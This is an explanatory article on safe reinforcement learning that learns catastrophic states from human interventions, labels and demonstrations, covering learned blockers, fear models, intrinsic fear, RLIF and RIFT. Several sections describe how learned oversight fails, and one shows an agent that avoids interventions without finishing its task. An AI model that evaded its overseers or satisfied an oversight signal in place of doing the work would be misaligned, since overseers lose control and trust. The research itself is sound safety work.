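# Learning which states are catastrophic from human interventions and labels

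## Why would an AI system need people to tell it which states are catastrophic?

In reinforcement learning, a system learns how to behave by trying actions and collecting rewards. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the system to avoid certain outcomes, in some versions even while it is still learning. Somebody has to decide what those outcomes are, and one family of methods gets this information directly from people. A person watches the system and stops it when it is about to do harm, marks the moments when something went badly wrong, or performs the task safely so that the system can learn the same caution. A model trained on this input then replaces the person, since nobody can watch a machine for a hundred million steps. Researchers developed the main versions between 2016 and 2021, mostly on Atari video games and simulated robots.

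### Learning by trial and error

The learning system is called the agent. At each step, it observes its current situation, called the state, and picks an action. The state then changes, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines an MDP by a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities P, a reward function R and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The transition probabilities, also called the dynamics, give the chance of each possible next state for every state and action.

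A policy gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 100, and a reward a hundred steps away keeps about 37% of its value.

At the start, the agent knows neither P nor R. It learns about them by acting, and only about what it has tried or similar things. None of the five parts of an MDP marks a state as catastrophic, so a ruined robot can receive the same reward as a working robot that happens to earn nothing at that moment.

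### The box with two buttons

Suppose a box has two buttons that look alike. One gives a point every time it is pressed, and the other gives nothing and switches the box off for good. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, uses two environments like this, with the buttons swapped in one of them, to show that no algorithm can be safe in both.

The agent has no data before its first press, so it must choose that press the same way in both worlds. Let p be the probability that it presses the right-hand button first, and let T be the total number of presses. If the right-hand button is the bad one, the agent loses on average at least pT points. If the left-hand button is the bad one, it loses at least (1 − p)T. These add up to T, so in at least one of the worlds the agent loses on average at least half the points on offer, whatever p is. Researchers call the gap between what an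 agent earns and what the best policy would have earned its regret. Here regret grows in proportion to T, so more time does not repair the mistake.

Suppose an agent has three buttons and knows only that the third is safe and gives little reward. If it always presses that one, it survives but never learns whether another would have given a much larger reward. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which the agent cannot neglect an unexplored action because it may lead to paradise, and cannot risk it because it may lead to disaster. The agent can find out which only by pressing the button or hearing from someone who knows.

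The switched-off box is a trap, which *TW-CRL* (2025) formally defines as a state from which every action leads only to further trap states. The paper also notes that environments usually do not label such states or attach negative reward to them, so an agent can sit in one without any signal that it made an error. Kosoy defines a trap in terms of regret, as a state that forces the loss to grow linearly once the agent reaches it.

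### Why more exploration makes it worse

Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that the environment has no traps. One such assumption is that the environment is ergodic, meaning that a suitable policy can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. Mistakes aren't permanent in many practical testbeds either. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that an agent that loses at an Atari game simply starts the same game again, so it has no strong reason to explore carefully. But a robot that drives off a cliff may not get another attempt.

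Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents that explore thoroughly enough to become optimal in any computable environment. They proved that such an agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1, provided that the environment offers no way to earn near-maximal reward forever. The agent must keep trying everything, infinitely often, so if it remains able to destroy itself, it eventually does. Otherwise, it loses that ability, which for a capable system in the real world means losing many of its other abilities too. The theorem concerns idealised agents over infinite time and gives no rate for any system that people actually run, but it shows that better exploration alone can't be relied on to prevent catastrophe.

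Some measures of success also fail to count this damage. Asymptotic optimality, the property in that theorem, compares the agent with the best policy from the agent's current situation. An agent in a trap therefore scores perfectly, because no policy could do better from there. Kosoy makes a similar criticism of regret bounds that treat earlier episodes as given, and adds that algorithms with such guarantees over broad classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

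Someone who gives an AI system a large negative reward for a catastrophic outcome must already know which outcome is catastrophic, and the agent still has to reach that outcome to receive the penalty. Model-free agents learn from rewards without building a model of how the world works. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) points out that, without prior knowledge, such an agent avoids a catastrophic action only after trying that action or a similar one.

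Learning in a simulator is a better option where an accurate one exists, because a simulated crash harms no one. Saunders and colleagues doubt that accurate simulators exist for many tasks involving people, which tend to be the safety-critical ones, because they would have to reproduce how people change their strategy in response to the machine. Plaut and colleagues add that a sufficiently general agent will meet situations in deployment that no controlled setting contained.

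The strongest objection is that model-based agents learn how the world works and can plan with that knowledge. Chemists avoid certain compounds that no human has ever touched, and Saunders and colleagues suggest that an agent might likewise learn from safe regions what would happen in dangerous ones. This can work when the safe regions are similar enough to the dangerous ones. It fails on the two-button box, where nothing observed before the first press helps predict what a press will do. Even an agent that predicted consequences perfectly would still need to know which ones are unacceptable.

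### Where the missing knowledge can come from

Plaut and colleagues group solutions to the Heaven or Hell problem into three kinds: assuming that the agent can recover from every error, giving it enough knowledge beforehand, or letting it get outside help. A surgical robot can make errors it cannot recover from, so it needs prior knowledge or outside help. Kosoy observes that people already have the knowledge needed for any task a person can accomplish, and the difficulty is getting it into the algorithm. Someone must either write it out as a formal specification or take part in the learning.

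People can write down which states are catastrophic in simple cases, but this quickly gets hard. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an off-road vehicle that should avoid terrain on which it would flip over. Any driver understands that instruction, but hardly anyone could turn it into a function of camera images, speed and slope. Much of this work therefore relies on people's reactions and behaviour, which they can supply without being able to state the rule behind them.

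Those reactions can reach the agent at different times. The overseer, the person who watches the agent, can block an action before it takes effect. Saunders and colleagues had a human check each proposed action in an Atari game and substitute a safe one when necessary. They then trained a classifier, the blocker, on these decisions so that it could take over the human's job. Only blocking lets the agent learn from its own dangerous attempts without any of them succeeding, but it requires constant attention and an environment slow enough for a human to step in.

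A person can also label a state afterwards. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) need only a person or signal that can recognise a catastrophe once it has occurred. They use these labels to train a fear model, a classifier that estimates the probability that a catastrophe will follow within a set number of steps. This is much less demanding for the person, but the catastrophe has to happen first, probably several times. Their stated aim is to stop agents from making the same mistake over and over. In *When to Ask for Help* (2022), people instead label visited states as reversible or irreversible, and the agent learns to avoid the irreversible ones and to request an intervention when it is stuck. It still enters some irreversible states while exploring.

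A person can also show an agent which states to avoid by doing the task. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two bridges. The reward favours reaching the goal quickly, and the lower bridge is the quicker way. In the real world there is a lion on the lower bridge, but the simulator in which the agent trains has no lion. An agent that trains on reward alone therefore takes the lower bridge, and in the real world the lion eats it. An expert who knows about the lion takes the upper bridge. From that slower choice the agent can infer that something forbids the lower bridge, though not what. Nobody is harmed or has to label anything, but the agent must know the reward to recognise that the expert gave some up by taking the upper bridge.

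An agent can also request demonstrations one action at a time, by asking a mentor what to do in an unfamiliar state, as in work by Kosoy and by Plaut and colleagues.

### Three definitions of a catastrophe

The three papers that train a blocker, a fear model and a set of constraints use different definitions of what the agent must avoid.

Saunders and colleagues define catastrophic actions as those "that the human overseer deems unacceptable under any circumstances", including at the start of training. They distinguish these from merely poor actions: a car that is learning to drive can be allowed to go too slowly, but it must never hit a pedestrian. Lipton and colleagues define avoidable catastrophes as states that, according to prior knowledge, an optimal policy should visit rarely or never. Anwar and colleagues use a cost function c, which assigns a cost to each state-action pair, and set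 the budget for total cost to zero. The constraint set is then C = {(s, a) : c(s, a) ≠ 0}, and a policy is acceptable only if its probability of ever producing a pair in C is zero. The learner is not given C and has to infer it from an expert's behaviour.

| | What is off limits | Where the judgment comes from | What stood for it in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues | Actions in a given state | The overseer's decisions to block, made live | Pong: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen. Space Invaders: shooting one's own barriers. Road Runner: dying on Level 1 |
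| Lipton and colleagues | States | Prior knowledge, applied as labels after the event | Falling off a hill, dropping a balanced pole or running the cart off the screen, losing a life in three Atari games |
| Anwar and colleagues | Pairs of state and action | The habits of a demonstrator who obeys the rules | Simulated robots going backwards past a set line, stepping back and forth over one reward tile instead of completing laps |

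The definitions give different results in Pong. Nothing bad happens in the ordinary game when the paddle nears the bottom of the screen, and the best player has no reason to stay away. Saunders and colleagues stipulated that going there was a catastrophe, which is enough to make it one under their definition. It would not qualify under the definition of Lipton and colleagues, because an optimal policy for the normal game would go there whenever the ball did. Lipton and colleagues' definition depends on the reward being roughly right, so that the best policy and the safe policy seldom differ. Saunders and colleagues allow the two to conflict, in which case the overseer's judgment takes precedence.

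Anwar and colleagues use the broadest definition. They treat a constraint as a rule that forbids certain states or actions whatever the reward, a definition that later work has kept. C can therefore include a speed limit as well as a cliff edge, and the backward-running robots in their experiments were in no danger. The method cannot distinguish rules that prevent disasters from rules that exist for other reasons.

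None of the three definitions works without a human judgment. Saunders and colleagues avoid formalising the concept and leave it to the supervisor. Lipton and colleagues label every lost life a catastrophe while remarking that lives lost in Atari are inconsequential, so the label records the researchers' decision. In the third case, C is whatever the demonstrator happened to respect. Irreversibility depends on the dynamics and not on anyone's opinion, but it isn't enough to identify a catastrophe. A broken egg is irreversible and hardly a catastrophe, while a lost Atari life is reversible and counts as one in two of the three papers. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, define catastrophe as irreparable harm, but someone still has to decide what counts as harm. People therefore use the same block, label or demonstration to convey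 both a fact about what the agent cannot undo and a view about what matters.

### Before and after the point of no return

Engineers who study safe control distinguish a catastrophe from the point at which avoiding it can no longer be guaranteed. The failure set F contains the states in which the catastrophe has already happened. In Qadri and colleagues' example of a car driving through a forest, these are the states in which the car has hit a tree. The backward reachable tube of F contains every state from which the car can't be sure of avoiding F under worst-case wind, friction and other disturbances, however well it steers. A car heading at high speed for a tree two metres away is in the tube, although it hasn't hit anything yet. The edge of the tube is the point of no return, and its location depends on the car's dynamics. Better brakes, for example, shrink the tube without changing F.

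Lipton and colleagues define danger states differently, as states from which a catastrophe is reachable within a small number of steps. A car on a narrow lakeside road is in a danger state even though its driver can easily stay out of the water.

The longer the gap between the decisive error and the catastrophe, the harder the overseer's job. In the Pong experiment, the paddle could always move up just before it entered the forbidden zone, so the human only had to notice that it was about to enter. When the agent loses a point, however, the decisive error may have come hundreds of frames earlier. Saunders and colleagues restricted their experiments to catastrophes that the agent could avert at the last moment, and they expected their method to be more useful for those.

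A learned judgment can also fail under distribution shift, which is a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it is later used in. A blocker learns from the actions of an agent that still plays badly. As the agent improves, it reaches new parts of the game and proposes actions unlike any in the training data. When the aim is zero catastrophes, the blocker fails if it allows even one catastrophic action (a false negative).

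## How is a human who blocks dangerous actions replaced by a learned blocker?

Saunders and colleagues call their scheme human intervention reinforcement learning (HIRL). After the blocker is trained on the overseer's decisions, it replaces the overseer between the agent and the game for the rest of the agent's run.

### What the overseer does at each step

In state s, the agent proposes an action a, and the overseer sees both. If the action is acceptable, it goes through and the agent receives the ordinary reward. If the overseer considers the action catastrophic in that state, they send a safe action a* to the environment instead, and the agent receives a negative reward r*, the penalty, in place of R(s, a*). In both cases, the program stores the pair (s, a) with a binary label for whether the overseer blocked the action.

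Blocking alone would keep the game safe, but the agent wouldn't learn to avoid the blocked actions. It doesn't know that its action a was replaced with a*, so it would credit a with the result of a*. In Pong, the safe substitute is to move the paddle up. Without the penalty, an agent that pressed "down" at the edge of the forbidden zone would learn that "down" works as well there as "up".

The scheme only requires observing the agent's proposed actions and changing its rewards, so it does not depend on how the agent learns. The agent can estimate the value of each action, adjust its policy directly, or plan with a model of the world.

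### Training the blocker

For the first 4.5 hours of each experiment, a fresh agent played a slowed-down version of the game while one of the paper's authors, Saunders or Sastry, watched every frame. The researchers then paused the game and trained the blocker on the stored labels. The blocker oversaw the agent for another 12 to 24 hours at the game's usual speed.

The blocker is a convolutional network, a type of neural network suited to images. It takes a colour image of the screen and the proposed action, and estimates the probability that the overseer would block that action. Training adjusts the network to match the overseer's labels as closely as possible. The Pong blocker had only two convolutional layers of four filters each, and about 120 labelled catastrophes were enough to train it.

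The blocker stops an action when the network's estimated probability of catastrophe exceeds a threshold. Blocking a harmless action loses the agent a moment of play, but letting a catastrophic one through defeats the blocker's purpose. Saunders and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a very low threshold, which blocks many harmless actions, and raising it until the agent can learn the game. In Pong, if the threshold is too low, the paddle can hardly move down at all. They chose a threshold at which the blocker would miss none of the catastrophes gathered during oversight, rather than blocking only actions rated more likely than not to be catastrophic. The blocker could still miss catastrophes in states that look different from those gathered.

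A blocker that fully imitated the overseer would also learn which safe action to substitute, but Saunders and colleagues used fixed rules. In Pong the blocker always substituted "up", and in Space Invaders it removed "fire" from the agent's action but kept the movement. These rules work because there is one obvious way to avoid each catastrophe.

Collecting the labels was harder in Space Invaders than the short oversight period suggests. The agent starts on the left of the screen, and the catastrophe is shooting one of its own defensive barriers. After the overseer had blocked it from shooting the left barrier a few times, the agent stayed to the left of that barrier, where it received no penalties. For many episodes it never went under the other two, so the overseer had no examples to label there. Saunders and colleagues estimated that waiting for enough examples would have taken 70 hours.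 Instead, they started some episodes with the agent in the centre or on the right, and they corrected mistaken labels by hand. Both are possible in a game, but nobody can put a real vehicle on the verge of every possible accident to collect examples.

### Zero catastrophes in Pong and Space Invaders

Agents with oversight had no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders and learned to play both games well, while agents without it had more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. Most of that difference comes from how the catastrophes were defined. In Pong, the off-limits zone was a rule the researchers added, not part of the game. In Space Invaders, shooting one's own barriers is a bad strategy, but the agents never became good enough to learn this. In Road Runner, the blocker reduced catastrophes but didn't eliminate them.

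In the experiments by Saunders and colleagues, blocked agents improved faster than agents that received only penalties. The researchers had thought blocking might make the games harder to learn, because the same button would have different effects in different places, as if the dynamics had changed. They saw no such effect. Blocking can still rule out a good strategy. In Space Invaders, a player can shoot a slit through a barrier and attack from behind it, but the blocker prevents this. The agent in this experiment did not appear to use that strategy, so the rule did not lower its score, but a stronger player might have lost points.

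They also tested whether the Pong blocker would work for agents other than the one it was trained on, which used A3C, a method that adjusts the policy directly. They used it with A3C agents that had different network designs and settings, an A3C agent they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone, and an agent that used Double DQN, which learns a value for each action. The blocker stopped every catastrophe, and all the agents still mastered the game.

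This lets researchers try out many agents without repeating the human work. The agent trained to seek the catastrophe is the hardest of these tests, since it heads for the forbidden zone instead of occasionally wandering into it. But the zone has only one entrance, which looks much the same whichever agent is playing. The test shows that the blocker had learned the boundary of one simple region, but it is much weaker evidence about catastrophes that an agent can reach in many different ways.

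### Why penalties alone did not work

Saunders and colleagues tested whether the blocker could be removed once an agent had learned to avoid catastrophic actions from large penalties for each attempt. Their agent started out under the same human oversight. Afterwards, it still received penalties for catastrophic actions, but nobody blocked them.

In Pong, the penalty was larger than the highest total reward the agent could earn in an episode, so entering the zone could never be worthwhile. The agent learned to avoid the zone most of the time, but its rate of catastrophes levelled off above zero. The same happened in the other games. The Space Invaders result is weaker evidence, because the learning method there reduced every reward to +1 or −1. A single penalty could not outweigh the points the agent might gain after a catastrophe, so some of its catastrophes may have increased its total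 reward.

That explanation does not apply to Pong, where the likely cause is catastrophic forgetting, meaning that a neural network loses old knowledge as it learns new things. The term is unrelated to catastrophes in the game. Saunders and colleagues explain in a short 2018 version of the paper that once the agent has learned to avoid a catastrophic action, its new experience contains no examples of that action. As the network keeps training on this new experience, it gradually forgets to avoid the action, and the agent tries it again.

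### The forgetting test

Saunders and colleagues checked this explanation by counting how often the Pong agent attempted a catastrophe while the blocker was protecting it. Each attempt would have been a real catastrophe without the blocker. The agent still made about one attempt every 80 episodes long after it had mastered the game.

There were two possible causes. An A3C agent samples its actions from its policy's probabilities, so it might pick a bad action by chance, or continued learning might be making it forget what it had learned. The researchers tested both by making the agent always take its most probable action, setting its learning rate to zero so that the network stopped changing, and combining the two. The table gives the number of attempted catastrophes per episode, with standard errors in brackets.

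| | Network still learning (learning rate 0.0001) | Network frozen (learning rate 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses at random from its policy | 0.012 (0.004) | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Agent always takes its most probable action | 0.079 (0.017) | 0 (0) |

Removing the randomness while the agent was still learning raised the rate of attempted catastrophes more than sixfold, to 0.079. Freezing the network reduced the rate to a quarter of its original level, and attempts stopped only when the researchers also removed the randomness. Saunders and colleagues do not explain the increase. One plausible reason is that when the network drifts until it ranks the catastrophic action highest, an agent without randomness attempts that action every time.

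They also tracked the probability that the policy gave to a catastrophic action. After the agent had mastered Pong, this probability kept moving between one in a billion, which is appropriate, and 0.3, which is high enough that the agent would soon try the action again. The test shows that ongoing changes to the network cause most of the attempts. Forgetting is the best explanation, although other kinds of instability during training could produce the same pattern. The evidence comes from one game and one learning method.

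Saunders and colleagues froze the blocker's network after the oversight phase, so the agent's later experience cannot erase what the blocker learned from the overseer. They did not freeze the agent during training, because a frozen agent cannot learn. The blocker has to stay in place because the agent's good behaviour depends on it. Removing it while the Pong agent was still learning would lead to a catastrophe roughly once every 80 episodes. However, a frozen blocker cannot learn about dangers that appear later.

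### Catastrophes that can be avoided at the last moment

Saunders and colleagues experimented only with catastrophes that the agent can avoid at the last moment, which they call "locally avoidable". This restriction makes every part of the scheme easier.

The overseer needs no skill at the game beyond knowing one action that prevents the catastrophe. The labels are also easy to learn from, because the screen image at the moment of the block shows why the action is dangerous. A fixed rule such as "move up" can then supply the replacement action.

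None of this holds for losing a point in Pong. The overseer would have to recognise a position as lost while the ball is still far away, and whether it is lost depends on how well the agent plays from there. Blocking in the final frame would be useless because no safe action remains to substitute for the agent's. If the overseer instead labelled the frame with the decisive error, perhaps hundreds of frames earlier, nothing in that image would look wrong. Driving involves both kinds of catastrophe. A driver can often brake before hitting a pedestrian, but braking may come too late on an icy bend that the car entered too fast.

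The zero-catastrophe results therefore come from the easiest kind of case.

### Combining the blocker with planning

In *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019) gave the agent a learned model of its environment so that it would rarely propose dangerous actions, leaving the blocker less to do.

The agent first explored at random for 50 episodes to collect training data for a network that predicts the next state and reward. For the next 150 episodes, it planned by using the network at each step to predict the outcomes of many random action sequences, then taking the first action of the best one. Its successful runs then provided the starting point for an ordinary model-free agent, which trained for another 1,000 episodes. A person blocked unsafe actions for the first 25 episodes, up to 1,000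 steps, and a learned blocker did so from then on.

The experiments used two small grid worlds. In a four-by-four grid, the agent had to reach a goal without stepping into fire. In Island Navigation, it had to avoid water and saw its surroundings as small images. The table shows how many catastrophes each version had during training.

| | Model-free agent | Model-free agent with blocker | Planning agent | Planning agent with blocker |
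|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with fire | 162 | 54 | 49 | 7 |
| Island Navigation | 188 | 157 | 100 | 22 |

Prakash and colleagues summarise this as a fivefold reduction in catastrophic states, but their counts suggest a larger one. When both agents had a blocker, the planning agent had between seven and eight times fewer catastrophes than the model-free agent. Planning without a blocker did about as well as a blocker without planning in the fire grid, and clearly better in Island Navigation. These results support the suggestion that a model-based agent can avoid catastrophes partly by predicting them, although a model is easy to learn in a grid with sixteen squares.

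Catastrophes still occurred in both environments, which could not have been predicted from the blocker's test scores. Prakash and colleagues tested their blockers on decisions held back from training. After 1,000 steps of human oversight, the blocker trained alongside the planning agent caught every catastrophic action in the Island Navigation test set, yet the agent still had 22 catastrophes. The blocker trained alongside the model-free agent caught 96%, and its agent had 157 catastrophes. Prakash and colleagues note how hard it is to train a blocker for states the agent has never encountered. A held-out test set contains mostly the kind of situation the overseer has already seen.

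They also report that planning produced a better blocker. Its overall accuracy averaged 88% across four sizes of training set, against 69% for the model-free version, because it raised fewer false alarms. They claim that it caught a higher share of catastrophic actions on average, but their four results average 98% for it and 98.5% for the model-free version.

### Learning from the moment of intervention

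In HIRL, the overseer's decisions train a separate classifier, while the agent learns its task from the game's score. Many real tasks have no score. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong et al., 2023) replaces the task reward with a reward based on the interventions. The agent receives −1 for the step just before a person intervenes and 0 for every other step. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the agent to provoke as few interventions as possible.

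Luo and colleagues wanted to improve on interactive imitation. In DAgger, the best-known such method, an expert states what they would have done in the situations the learner gets into, and the learner copies it. In a variant called HG-DAgger, the expert takes over the controls when something goes wrong. Both methods depend on how good the expert's actions are, but it is often easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. If a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision, a car that copies the driver learns to slam on the brakes, while a car that learns to avoid the intervention can learn to stay out of that situation. This partly addresses catastrophes that are not locally avoidable, because reinforcement learning passes the −1 for an intervention back to the earlier choices that led to it.

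They also derived a limit on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one:

V* − V ≤ min{V* − V_ref, V* − V_exp} + δε/(1 − γ)

V* is the expected total reward of the best possible policy, and V is that of the learned policy. V_exp is the value of the policy the person follows after taking over, and V_ref is the value of the standard the person uses to judge the agent. The person intervenes when an action falls short of that standard by more than δ, and ε measures how often the learned policy departs from the person's choices. The equivalent limit for DAgger contains only V* − V_exp, so RLIF has the advantage when people judge better than they act. With γ = 0.99, the last term equals 100δε, so the guarantee weakens quickly as the person becomes more tolerant and δ grows. The proof assumes that people would never intervene against their own way of acting.

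The experiments used simulated experts of varying skill and a scale where a reference expert scores 100. In a task where a one-legged robot hops forward, RLIF reached 108 with an expert that scored only about 15, while HG-DAgger reached 25. With a nearly perfect expert, this advantage could disappear. On a two-legged walking task, one variant of HG-DAgger scored 113 and RLIF scored 109. Much of the information came from when the expert intervened. When the expert intervened at random moments in a task with a robotic hand and a pen, the average score dropped from 78 to 35.

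Luo and colleagues also had a person supervise a real robot arm. The arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, and succeeded every time after six rounds of training that took about 20 minutes. It learned to unfold a cloth with a 95% success rate after seven rounds. These figures measure task success, and Luo and colleagues leave the safety of this kind of exploration to future work. RLIF also has no permanent blocker, so any caution the agent learns is stored in the same network that keeps changing during training.

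### When avoiding interventions is not enough

An agent that only tries to avoid interventions may do so without completing its task. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) demonstrated this in Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land. A simulated overseer stopped the craft whenever it descended too fast close to the ground. An agent trained with RLIF learned to avoid these stops by staying away from the ground.

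Pronovost and colleagues explain the result by asking which policies remain once an agent has minimised its interventions. This depends on φ(s, a), the probability that the overseer intervenes when the agent takes action a in state s. If the overseer objects to every departure from the best action, only the best policy avoids all interventions, so the agent has to find it. If the overseer objects only to one bad action in one state, nearly every policy avoids interventions. Most of these policies are useless, but RLIF's reward does not distinguish between them. Pronovost and colleagues prove that, in the limit, RLIF then behaves like an agent with a reward of zero everywhere, which chooses as randomly as it can among actions that avoid interventions.

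Safety oversight tends to give an agent no information about the rest of its task, because the person steps in only to prevent disasters. Saunders and colleagues did not have this problem because their agents still received the game's score. An agent in Pong could avoid the bottom of the screen by hardly moving, but it would lose points.

The same analysis explains why catastrophes that are not locally avoidable are harder. An action can have φ(s, a) = 0, so that no overseer would object to it, and still lead to states from which an intervention is inevitable. A careful agent has to avoid this action, but a classifier that copies the overseer's blocks would let it through. An agent trained to minimise interventions over time can learn to avoid it.

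As a remedy, Pronovost and colleagues add a prior policy π₀ that captures some knowledge of the task, usually from demonstrations. Their method, RIFT, penalises the agent for interventions and for straying from π₀. It landed the craft successfully and did better than RLIF in simulated walking and running tasks, with the largest gains where interventions carried little information and the prior policy was good. It kept its advantage when interventions were delayed or contained random errors. But RIFT can't supply task knowledge that the prior policy lacks. With a prior trained only on the intervention signal, which succeeded nearly half the time, RIFT hardly changed the success rate. All of these experiments used simulated overseers, so they do not show how well RIFT works with real people.

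### Have these methods made training safer?

Work since 2025 has mostly aimed at faster learning, and it measures safety in different ways. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (Peng, Liu and Zhou, 2025) trained two real robots from interventions without a reward. When the person took over, the method assigned a value of +1 to the person's action and −1 to the robot's proposed action. It then passed these values back to earlier moments, as reinforcement learning does with rewards. It also trained the robot to imitate the person directly.

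A wheeled delivery robot learned to move along a corridor while avoiding obstacles and people, using only camera images. Training took less than 15 minutes in total, including about seven minutes of human supervision. In 20 trials of each skill after training, the robot stopped for a person who suddenly appeared in front of it and then moved on correctly every time, compared with 12 times for a robot that had only imitated recorded demonstrations. It also passed a person who was walking around it in 18 trials, compared with 9 for the imitating robot. Peng and colleagues do not count collisions during training, which HIRL was designed to keep at zero.

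In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025), a program showed the human overseer of a simulated car its predicted path for the next ten steps, about one second, so the person could take over before the car reached a dangerous position. The program learned from each intervention about several future states as well as the present one, assuming the person would prefer the same correction in all of them. Extending the correction four steps ahead worked best, because beyond that it was too often wrong for the later states.

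After 10,000 training steps and 12 minutes with a real person, the car reached its destination in 76% of test drives. The person controlled the car for 29% of the training steps. Proxy Value Propagation, an earlier method by some of the same authors, reached 46% while the person controlled the car for 49% of the steps. The human expert reached 95%. Cai and colleagues also plot the safety cost of each training episode, but their main comparison between methods covers test performance and human effort, so it doesn't show how much safer the predicted paths made training.

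Real overseers are also inconsistent, which is a problem for any method that treats their decisions as correct labels. *GAINS* (2026) addresses this by having the agent estimate the whole range of results that might follow an action, rather than only the average, as most methods do. While exploring, the agent chooses actions whose bad outcomes are the least bad. The paper reports less unsafe exploration and faster training than existing intervention-based methods, in simulation and on two real robots. Measuring unsafe exploration is closer to HIRL's original aim than measuring a test score, but reducing it is a much weaker standard than preventing every catastrophe.

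In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a learned system takes over the overseer's work, as the blocker did in 2017. It decides when to intervene, which correction to make and when to return control to the robot. Unlike the blocker, it keeps learning alongside the robot's policy, so it can adapt as the robot improves. However, it may also forget what it has learned, which Saunders and colleagues guarded against by freezing the blocker. The method saves much of the overseer's effort, but a person is still needed as a safety backstop outside the learning process.

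## What does an agent learn from catastrophes labelled after they happen?

The fear model that Lipton and colleagues first circulated in 2016 and revised in 2018 learns from catastrophes that have already happened, whereas a blocker learns from actions that a person stopped. Their method, which they call intrinsic fear, trains a classifier to recognise the states that led up to each catastrophe, and lowers the value the agent places on entering similar states.

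Intrinsic fear changes only the agent's goal and never blocks an action, so the agent can still enter a catastrophic state. *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning* (Mahajan and Seymour, 2026) uses an older distinction between methods that change what the agent tries to achieve, as intrinsic fear does, and methods that change how it explores, as blocking does.

### From a catastrophe to a fear model

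The agent in these experiments is a deep Q-network (DQN). This neural network estimates Q(s, a), the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible. It learns from a store of past experience called the replay buffer. The fear model F, a second network with almost the same design, takes a state and returns a number between 0 and 1.

F learns from two more buffers, the danger buffer and the safe buffer. If an episode ends in a catastrophe at step 200 and the fear radius is 5, the algorithm puts the last five states before the catastrophe in the danger buffer and the first 195 in the safe buffer. If the catastrophe comes within the first few steps, every state of the episode counts as dangerous. After each step of play, F trains on a small batch with equal numbers of states from the two buffers, and learns to return 1 for danger states and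 0 for safe ones.

The equal numbers matter because catastrophes are rare. If only one training example in a thousand were a danger state, a network that always returned 0 would be right 99.9% of the time. But balancing distorts F's output, which Lipton and colleagues describe as the probability that a catastrophe will follow within the fear radius. Suppose 1% of all states precede a catastrophe, and some kind of state is equally common in both buffers. The true probability for that kind of state is 0.01, but F learns to return 0.5. F is therefore better at ranking states by danger than at estimating the probability of a catastrophe.

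The labels also depend on what the agent did in each state. A state at the edge of a cliff is a danger state by Lipton and colleagues' definition, but it goes into the safe buffer if the agent happened to walk away from it. F therefore learns how often the agent's past policies led to a catastrophe soon after visiting a state, and old labels may overstate the danger to an agent that has since improved.

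### The changed learning target

An ordinary DQN learns by moving Q(s, a) towards a target, which is the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state s′. Intrinsic fear subtracts a penalty from that target:

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

The fear factor λ sets the size of the penalty. If the step ends the episode in a catastrophe, the target is r − λ. Because F returns high values a few steps before the catastrophe, the agent receives a penalty for approaching danger as well as for the catastrophe itself, and Q-learning passes the penalty back to still earlier choices.

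Intrinsic fear also guards against forgetting, which is probably why penalties alone failed in Pong. It stores danger states in a separate buffer, so F keeps training on them after the replay buffer has discarded them. This is practical because catastrophes are rare.

Lipton and colleagues raised the fear factor λ gradually from zero to its full value because training with large values was more stable that way. An untrained fear model gives no useful signal anyway, but the schedule makes the penalty weakest early in training, when the agent knows least.

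### A hill with a fatal edge

Lipton and colleagues designed a small game, Adventure Seeker, to show the problem. A player stands on a hill that slopes up to the right. The player's position s is a number between 0 and 1, and each turn gives a reward of s, so the reward grows as the player climbs. Each move shifts the player 0.01 left or right, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. A player who goes past either end falls off, and the episode ends.

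At 0.98, a step to the right leads on average to 0.99, with a 16% chance of falling. At 0.99, the same step carries a 50% chance of falling. Stepping right instead of left gains about 0.02 in reward on the next turn, while a player who hovers around 0.9 can earn about 0.9 per turn for as long as the game lasts. The best policy is to step right below some threshold and left above it.

An ordinary DQN quickly learned a good policy, but with further training it ended up moving right in every state, because the reward keeps rising until the edge. Lipton and colleagues compare this to a robot barber that gets better feedback the closer it shaves, until it cuts the customer.

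The agents with intrinsic fear used a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 40, which reached full strength after 1,000 steps. If F returns 0.5 for a state near the edge, the target drops by 20, which is as much as the player could earn in twenty turns at the top of the hill. Every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs and then survived indefinitely, and its reward grew too large to plot.

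Lipton and colleagues also tried showing the DQN its past catastrophes more often during training, without a fear model. This did no better than the ordinary DQN. They concluded that remembering the catastrophe is not enough and that the agent needs a danger zone around it. The evidence comes from very simple environments.

### Choosing how early fear begins

In Cart-Pole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. It fails if the pole falls to either side or the cart runs off either end of the screen. With a fear radius of 5, which was enough on the hill, some agents survived for millions of steps and others kept failing.

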